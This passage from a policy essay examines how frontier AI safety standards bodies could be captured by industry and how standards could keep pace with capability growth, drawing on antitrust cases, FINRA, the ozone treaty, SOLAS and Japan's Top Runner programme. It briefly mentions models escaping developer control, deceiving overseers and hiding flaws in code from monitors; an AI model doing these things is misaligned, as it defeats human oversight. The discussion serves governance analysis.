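Firms can also take over the vote on a standard, as American steel companies did in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments copy into law. The code allowed builders to run wiring through steel pipes, known as conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the next edition allow plastic as well. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

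Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied supplied 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and their group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting.

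The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the result because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking any.

Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that American law protects companies that lobby governments, and that the code was in practice a step towards legislation. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A company may argue its case with accurate evidence before a private standards body, but it risks liability if it fills the body with voters who share its interest in keeping a competitor out.

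The damages covered only the sales that Indian Head lost because of the code's own influence on the market, not losses caused by governments that had made the code law. That limit matters for licensing because a standard written into licence conditions takes effect mainly through the law, where lobbying is better protected.

The standards body itself can also be liable for its volunteers' conduct. In the early 1970s an executive of McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on a device made by a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not known of the scheme.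 This liability gives standards bodies a strong reason to monitor their volunteers.

Antitrust law does much less about a standard that is too weak. Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales, but a lenient safety test shuts nobody out of the market, so the people it endangers have no competition claim. The law may even discourage a strict standard, because if Alder and Birch agree to release models more slowly, they are restricting supply, which can be illegal between competitors. Agreeing to use a lenient test carries less legal risk.

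*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that AI companies have described antitrust law as the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House accord gave federal approval to their regular meetings on safety standards, and Austin compares this approval to a soft antitrust waiver. It protects the companies only while they agree on things the government wants, because the administration could still threaten to prosecute coordination it disliked, such as a joint slowdown.

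### What FINRA does

The main American plans for an AI standards body borrow from FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches for market manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded mainly by fees from its members.

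Two features limit the influence of those members. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises the organisation. To relax a rule, FINRA normally has to file the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

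Congress requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning. The industry pays for the system and helps run it, but "self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name because membership is compulsory and a public agency has the last word on the rules.

### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry authority

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Developers would share those models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for skills such as hacking and for signs of deception, and replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter.

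Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough.

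The proposal addresses one of the methods above. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body eventually to build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The proposal addresses internal use less well, because the review begins only when a release is near.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised Hassabis' idea for AI standards, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from the first day.

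The White House considered a FINRA-style body under the SEC. Fortune (2026) noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That would make the SEC a convenient supervisor, though its expertise is in finance.

The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan reported. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

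Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from that report.

The authority would support outside testing before release, certify auditors, write rules for reporting incidents and turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough testing alone.

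| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mainly member fees | Mostly industry | AI companies |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts, but no stated majority | No composition announced |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later required for release | Undecided |
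| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of the US market, once compulsory | None announced |
| Outside appeal | SEC, then the courts | Not specified | None announced |

The plan therefore keeps FINRA's funding model but so far lacks the supervision that makes that model tolerable. Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and sees little chance of the AI authority getting a similar supervisor. SEC oversight can also fail, since both the SEC and FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years. But without a supervisor, the founders could lower a standard just by agreeing to do so.

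The authority would also set the benchmarks for classifying models as frontier models. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations but might have to comply later, according to 李. Some people in the industry fear a barrier to new competitors, a case of raising rivals' costs. In September the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, but its complaint deserves an answer as long as the founders alone decide who may join.

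### Separating the rule from the money

Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid an agency to rate how likely the bundle was to pay out. The bank could show the bundle to several agencies and hire the most generous one, so strict agencies lost business. Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

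This happened without anyone needing to bribe an analyst, because the agencies knew the customer could go elsewhere. AI evaluators would face the same pressure if Alder could choose among five of them.

To avoid it, Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs from the start:

- Specification means deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for it.
- Infrastructure means the shared testing tools. The companies could fund these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs common AI benchmarks.
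- Evaluation means running the tests. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do it. One possible pairing is RAND, for its national security expertise, and the digital rights group CDT.

In the invented clause on network attacks, neutral experts would choose the threshold of ten, the companies would pay for the fifty simulated networks, and a separate institution would run the attempts. Alder could not punish a bad result by cutting the budget of the experts who chose the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw.

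The weak point is the infrastructure, because the engineers who build the fifty networks also decide how well to defend them. Defenses that are too weak or too strong would make the threshold meaningless. The specification body would need the right to inspect and reject the tools. It would also need funding, perhaps from governments, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say how much it would cost.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the main idea. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported results just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande, Nicholas Ryan and the state regulator changed this system for a random half of 473 factories. Auditors in that group worked at randomly assigned factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

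*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and that the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of this came from paying auditors out of a central fund. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model can deceive its overseers. Even so, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report.

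### Boeing and the nuclear operators

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees certify parts of their own designs on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX. Software on the plane could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

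Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. In a 2021 settlement, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and answered the question reported potential undue pressure. These employees knew the aircraft well, but their decisions could delay their own employer's schedule.

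The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that often includes specialists from other companies. It grades the plants and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

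Sudden automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. For years, both INPO and the commission missed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, until workers discovered the damage in 2002.

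Both systems relied on industry expertise and operated under a government regulator, so neither feature explains why the results differed. INPO's inspectors worked for a separate organisation, or for companies that would suffer if the inspected plant had an accident. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one disaster could have shut down the whole industry. Most nuclear companies also sold electricity in separate territories, so a delay at one plant seldom brought customers to another, whereas Boeing would have lost orders to Airbus if it had delayed an aircraft.

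INPO's warnings seem to have counted for more once the government had shown that it would act on the same problem. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and its top executives left.

Frontier AI developers share some of the danger that made INPO possible, since a disaster at Alder could lead to severe restrictions on Birch. But Alder and Birch compete as hard as Boeing and Airbus, and an inspector from Birch could take Alder's secrets back to Birch. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors instead of inspectors borrowed from rivals, and a regulator that could stop a model. No such regulator yet backs the planned industry authority.

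### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A company can also influence the law that creates a safety regime. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

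The draft would require independent evaluators to assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

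If an evaluator found that Alder's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. No other agency could suspend it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

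The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm Alder, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports this criticism and several others.

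Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves and would not need a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, includes requirements for evaluators. Competition between evaluators isn't always harmful. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them to public goals. Anthropic's draft also had competing evaluators, but no licence that the government could revoke for lax work.

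Hashim also criticised the draft's rigidity. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the draft would override several state laws on frontier AI. Stronger rules would therefore require a new act of Congress. But Hashim considered the draft's provisions on company security, escapes from containment and AI research by AI systems better than the FRONTIER Act's.

In June, by contrast, Anthropic's Amodei had called for an agency that could block or withdraw models, The Decoder reported. The company also wanted to keep state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals, according to Quartz (2026).

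Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded publicly that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He said the company would revise the wording on state laws to leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his response.

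Cimino argued that blocking is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold, which came from California law. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz, who wanted the government to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible.

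On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process. He had not read the text himself, and the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The draft would not pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it never became a rule and the motive is disputed. Hashim saw business interests prevailing over safety, but also described Anthropic as the target of a capricious government, which is a real reason to want a court involved. The effect of the text is easier to judge than the motive. The draft combined a high threshold, evaluators paid by the developer and a slow procedure, each of which would have been less worrying alone. Writing the first version also gave the company an advantage, because legislators who start from a company's text have to find each weakness before they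 can remove it.

### How well the safeguards work

A public majority on the board is useful but fragile. On a board of eleven public and ten industry members, the industry can win a vote eleven to ten by persuading one public member. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull a board away from its public purpose. A former AI executive who still owns shares should not count as a public member. Public members also need their own technical staff, or they will depend on Alder to explain its own test.

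Neutral funding has the best evidence behind it, provided that the developer can no longer choose its evaluator. A central fund would help little if Alder could still reject strict evaluators. The money could come from a compulsory levy on licensees, with a public body setting the amount several years ahead. It would still be industry money, which Nguyen and colleagues want to ban for specification, but no single company could withdraw its share after a bad result.

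Publishing votes takes little effort and lets outsiders compare each vote with the voter's employer. It would not have stopped the steel companies, whose plan depended on bringing enough voters, not on secrecy. The fire protection association now makes new members wait 180 days before they can vote at its technical meetings, which is a better defence against a sudden influx of voters. An AI standards body could also give each company and its affiliates a single vote. Neither measure would reveal a deal companies made before the meeting, so the body should also publish drafts and requests to change them.

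Limits on job moves have to cover people who join a standards body as well as those who leave it. Sriram Krishnan left his post as a White House AI adviser in June 2026. By September, the three companies planning the industry authority had reportedly approached him about becoming its chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A waiting period could cover such moves, though it would also deter some candidates. Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a profession with stable careers and its own conflict-of-interest rules, which would partly address Karpf's objection about pay.

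Outside appeal is the safeguard most likely to be given to the wrong parties. Brokers can appeal when FINRA is too harsh, but a captured body is too lenient. If Alder persuades a standards body to raise the threshold from ten networks to fifteen, Alder will not appeal, and Birch may welcome the change. Evaluators, public-interest groups and other governments in the scheme would need the right to challenge it. The appeal body should also be able to judge whether the decision was sound, not just whether it followed the rules. The fire protection association's board checked only for a broken rule and found none.

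Licensees could also use appeals to cause delay, challenging every stricter standard to keep the old one in force for a year. The stricter of the two versions should therefore apply until the appeal ends, with a short deadline for the decision. This would sometimes burden a developer needlessly, but it would remove the incentive to appeal just to gain time.

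## Revising standards as capabilities grow

Frontier models improve so quickly that a few months' delay in revising a standard can matter. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software work.

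Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. If that rate held for two years, they would grow about a hundredfold, and a rule written for models that can do an hour's work would then apply to models that can do about 100 hours' work.

### Review cycles and the arithmetic of delay

ISO committees usually take about three years to write a standard, and ISO then reviews it at least every five years. AI rules have shorter cycles, but most are still long compared with 3.6 months.

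| Review cycle | Interval | Growth in time horizon between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's suggestion for compute thresholds | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Miotti and Wasil's minimum for compute thresholds | 1 year | 10 times |
| EU code of practice, as its chairs recommended | 2 years | 100 times |
| General evaluation of the EU's AI Act | 4 years | 10,000 times |
| Existing ISO standards | 5 years | 100,000 times |

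The last two growth figures are too large to treat as forecasts. A 100,000-fold rise from one hour would mean handling tasks that take a person about 50 working years, and nobody knows how to test for that. But the first three rows cover periods short enough for the trend to continue.

The doubling time is the most certain part of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error in either direction, the horizons would grow between 67 and 170 times in two years. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. That is about four months of progress at the current pace, so regulators could easily be wrong by that much about when models cross a threshold.

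A time horizon a hundred times longer doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous. Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator should therefore use the trend in time horizons to decide how often to review a standard, and tests for specific dangers to decide what to change.

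The pace of capability growth may also change before a slow revision is finished. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

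### Adjusting the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, countries can change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers more quickly than they can add new ones. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. Changing a limit requires only an "adjustment", which enters into force automatically, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains.

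Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, adjustments start from regular expert assessments. The secretariat sends out a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, so a country that can't accept it has to leave the treaty.

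The whole process therefore takes at least a year. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect about eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow almost fivefold in that time.

Adjustments worked well for ozone. The parties used them to phase out chlorofluorocarbons faster in rich countries without waiting for 100 or more parliaments to ratify the change. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower the threshold in the invented clause from ten test networks to eight. But covering a danger the treaty didn't mention would require a full amendment, and new dangers are more common in AI than new chemicals are in refrigeration. The founders could reduce this problem by naming broad categories of risk at the start and leaving the tests and numbers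 to adjustments.

### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used to have a much slower procedure. Under the 1960 version of its main safety treaty, known as SOLAS, a change took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Doing nothing had the same effect as refusing, so a change could fail even if few governments opposed it. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists a 1971 amendment to a different treaty, on oil tanks, as "not yet in force".

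In 1974 governments adopted a new version of SOLAS that uses tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party unless enough of them object by a deadline. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* sets out the steps:

- A two-thirds majority of the countries voting in IMO's safety committee adopts a technical amendment.
- Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one year if the committee chooses.
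- The amendment fails if more than a third of the countries object, or if the objectors own at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.
- Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the countries that objected.

Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months. If a country objects, other countries no longer have to recognise its ship certificates on the matter in dispute. That may help explain why i-law's list of more than 50 sets of amendments, up to 2018, mentions only one objection, from Britain. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year without this penalty.

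The system has slowed down again since then, partly because IMO decided in 2014 to spare shipowners frequent changes by having most amendments take effect on fixed dates four years apart. Under IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), an ordinary amendment adopted just after 1 July 2018 could not take effect until January 2024. Asking for early compliance can limit the harm from such delays. In June 2025 the committee adopted safer arrangements for transferring harbour pilots between vessels, which become binding in January 2028. IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) invited countries to apply them sooner.

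Licensees could copy tacit acceptance with a much shorter deadline, such as 30 days, because ten developers can read a proposal faster than 160 governments. They should be more careful with the tonnage test, because if the regime measured size by computing power and Alder ran half the world's frontier chips, Alder could block every change alone. The right to opt out is also more dangerous in AI. A ship built to an older standard mainly endangers its own crew and the nearby coast, while a developer that opts out of a security rule could lose control of a model that anyone could then use.

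### Fixing the date in advance

Some rules tighten on dates written into them. The ozone treaty now lists the steps for chlorofluorocarbons: a freeze at 1986 levels, a limit of 25% of that level from 1994, and zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. Each step takes effect without a new vote, so companies can plan for it, and those that dislike it have to assemble a majority to stop it.

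A compute threshold suits this method. If developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could fall automatically to 5 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two. A yearly check could correct the schedule if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected. Capability thresholds are harder to schedule because nobody can say today what score on a hacking test should worry regulators in 2028.

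An expiry date sets a deadline for a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody reaches one. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004, and opponents of the ban had only to prevent a vote. Under EU pesticide law, the permission expires instead, so the manufacturer has to apply for renewal with fresh evidence. Yet when regulators fell behind with their review of the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU extended its permission for a year while they finished.

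Suppose the five licensees, whose ideal stringencies are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, need unanimity to replace an expired rule of 3. If the standard then returns to 1, the least ambitious licensee can again hold everyone to 3. If it instead rises automatically to 7, that licensee has to persuade the others to accept a lower standard, and the two most ambitious will refuse. A safety regime should therefore let permissions expire, and replace an expired threshold with a stricter temporary rule.

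### Top Runner: the best product becomes the standard

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, sets energy standards for appliances and cars. Officials find the most efficient product on sale in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain size, and make its performance the target for all manufacturers. They may set the target slightly higher if further progress seems feasible. For small air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3 to 4% better than the best model of 2005, according to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017).

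Manufacturers then have three to ten years to catch up, according to a presentation from APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum. A company complies if its products meet the target on average, weighted by sales. The government can publicise a failure, order the company to improve and finally impose penalties, according to *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*.

With this approach, officials don't have to guess what is possible, because a competitor has already done it. The government's guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), says a clear target also shortens the negotiations. According to bigEE, a website on energy-efficient buildings and appliances, refrigerators became 43% more efficient between 2005 and 2010, compared with the 21% a study had expected. Some of that improvement would have happened without the policy, and exceeding a cautious forecast is only weak evidence that the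 policy worked.

The programme can also stall. *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (The Nation, 2021) reports that Japan was planning its first revision in 15 years of the targets for household air conditioners. Officials had a method for choosing the next target, but it didn't require them to choose one.

An AI version would apply to safeguards. Suppose Alder's monitoring system catches 95 of 100 flaws that a model has hidden in its code, while other licensees' systems catch between 70 and 90. The next standard would require every licensee to catch 95 within, say, six months. The AI version would have to drop compliance by sales average, because nine well-monitored models don't make up for one that nobody can monitor.

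| Procedure | What triggers a change | Vote | Time to effect | Right to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Expert assessment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | 6 months after notice | None |
| Tacit acceptance under SOLAS | A government's proposal | Two-thirds, then no large objection | At least 18 months | Yes, at a price |
| Scheduled tightening | A date | None when the date arrives | Known years ahead | Only agreed exemptions |
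| Expiry | A date | Needed to keep or replace the rule | Immediate | None |
| Top Runner | A review of the market | None by manufacturers | 3 to 10 years | None, but averages count |

### Why a firm might hide its best work

Alder has a reason not to show that its monitor catches 95 flaws. If it reports 85, the next standard will be easier to meet, and Alder will have some slack if the monitor works less well on its next model. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They first described it in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher one the next year.

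Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied how Japanese television makers responded to Top Runner energy-efficiency standards. Officials set one such standard around February 2009, and it applied from April 2012. The average television in the study reached 74.5% of the target in 2008 and 140% in 2011. Much of that rise could have been ordinary progress, so Amano and Ohashi built an economic model to simulate which televisions each firm would have released under different rules. In the simulations, firms often held back efficient products to get a looser standard. The study found no sign that firms did the opposite and improved their products to burden rivals with a stricter standard.

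Amano and Ohashi also recall a case from American car regulation. In the 1970s manufacturers said they could not meet new emission limits, and the government postponed the deadline. Two months later a major manufacturer announced that it had the technology.

Other research suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* describes an experiment in which people hid their ability when there was no competition. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, because people who hid their ability missed better offers. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of company surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results but that managers then considered the new targets easier, apparently because bosses raised them by less than performance had improved.

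Competition should make AI developers reluctant to hide abilities they can sell. Alder won't conceal how well its model writes software, but it has much less to lose by understating how well its monitor works, or how much its model could help someone attack a power grid, because few customers choose a model for either. Regulators therefore can't rely on competition to make developers disclose the results needed for a safety standard.

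They can make hiding harder by having outside evaluators measure the safeguards. They can also weaken the link between a firm's own result and its next target. Research at a large travel company, described by IESE, a Spanish business school, found that basing targets on comparable colleagues' performance helped avoid the ratchet effect. For AI, each licensee's target could be based on the best result among the others. This works less well when there are only five licensees who can guess one another's results, or when they all agree to hold back.

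### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Voting rules can also make a standard easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the original ozone treaty, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), the parties could cancel a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons only if two-thirds of those voting agreed and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the chemicals' use. A stricter limit needed the same majority, but those countries had to account for only half of the use. Countries with just over a third of the use could therefore block a cancellation, but blocking a stricter limit took countries with more than half.

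The table applies the same idea to the five licensees.

| Votes to tighten | Votes to loosen | Rules that no vote can change |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | 5 only |
| Four | Four | 4 to 7 |
| Three | Four | 5 to 7 |
| Three | Five | 5 to 9 |

If tightening takes three votes and loosening takes four, any rule below 5 will rise, because the licensees with ideals of 5, 7 and 9 will vote to raise it. Once the rule reaches 7, the three least ambitious licensees can't lower it by themselves. A change in one company's leadership, or a bad quarter for the industry, is then less likely to weaken the standard.

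Licensees will sometimes tighten a rule by mistake. They can still undo it if loosening takes four of the five votes, but requiring all five would let a single licensee block the change. Suppose new evidence shows that a safeguard does little good, and every licensee's ideal falls by 2, to 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the rule stands at 7, the four licensees with lower ideals have enough votes to loosen it. If loosening took all five votes, the most ambitious licensee would keep the rule at 7.

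A useless rule is harder to remove when two licensees keep defending it because it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. One solution would be to require only three votes to remove a safeguard if the independent expert body concluded that it didn't reduce risk.

Licensees may also vote against tightening a standard if they fear they won't be able to undo a mistake. Suppose a new safeguard has an even chance of working. If it works, the middle licensee gains $1 billion a year for five years. If it fails, that licensee loses $2 billion a year until the rule is repealed. When the licensees can repeal a failure after one year, the middle licensee gains $1.5 billion on average (half of 5 minus half of 2), so it votes yes. When they can't repeal it for five years, the middle licensee loses $2.5 billion on average (half of 5 minus half of 10), and the vote fails. New safeguards could therefore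 begin with a one-year trial in which three votes can remove them, before the four-vote rule applies.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. American law forbids the Department of Energy from weakening its efficiency standards for appliances. In 2020 the department kept its limit on water use in showers but redefined "showerhead" so that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle shower could use the full amount. The next administration reversed the change a year later. Replacing one test with another could similarly loosen a frontier AI standard, since the new test might be stricter on hacking but easier on deception. The safest approach is to treat any such mixed change as loosening until evaluators have run the old and new tests on the same models.

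### When loosening is right

Strict rules can stay in force after the reasons for them no longer hold. In the 1980s, American regulators banned blood donations from any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, because early tests could miss a recent HIV infection. Much better tests were in use by about 2000, but the lifetime ban lasted until 2015. Regulators did not start asking all donors the same questions about recent risks until 2023.

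A frontier AI rule could become unnecessary in similar ways. Software companies might fix the weaknesses that a model could exploit, or a test might turn out to flag harmless models. Developers might also get better at controlling their models. OpenAI had this last case in mind when it proposed limits on capability that rise as safety methods improve.

Such a limit can rise without anyone accepting more risk. Suppose governments accept a 1% yearly chance that a model causes a serious incident. Without monitoring, today's most capable model would have a 10% chance, and a monitor that prevents 90% of incidents reduces it to 1%. A more capable model might start at 20%. Developers could release it once they had a monitor that prevented 95% of incidents, which would again leave a 1% chance. Raising the limit this way needn't require a four-vote majority, because the accepted risk stays the same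 and the original standard would already have stated the condition.

Nobody can yet estimate these percentages reliably for frontier AI. The developer that wants the limit to rise would also supply much of the evidence that its monitor had improved. Independent evaluators should have to confirm the improvement on the new model itself, because a monitor that caught 95% of one model's tricks might catch far fewer of its successor's. If they later found that the monitor had got worse, the limit should fall automatically.

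### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Another way to keep standards from falling behind is to slow the AI progress that makes them outdated. Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI as one of five principles for American law, along with duties to assess risks and admit outside evaluators. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

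Anthropic began with a 14-day wait. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the wait is an experiment and may grow longer. Weeks earlier, the company had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

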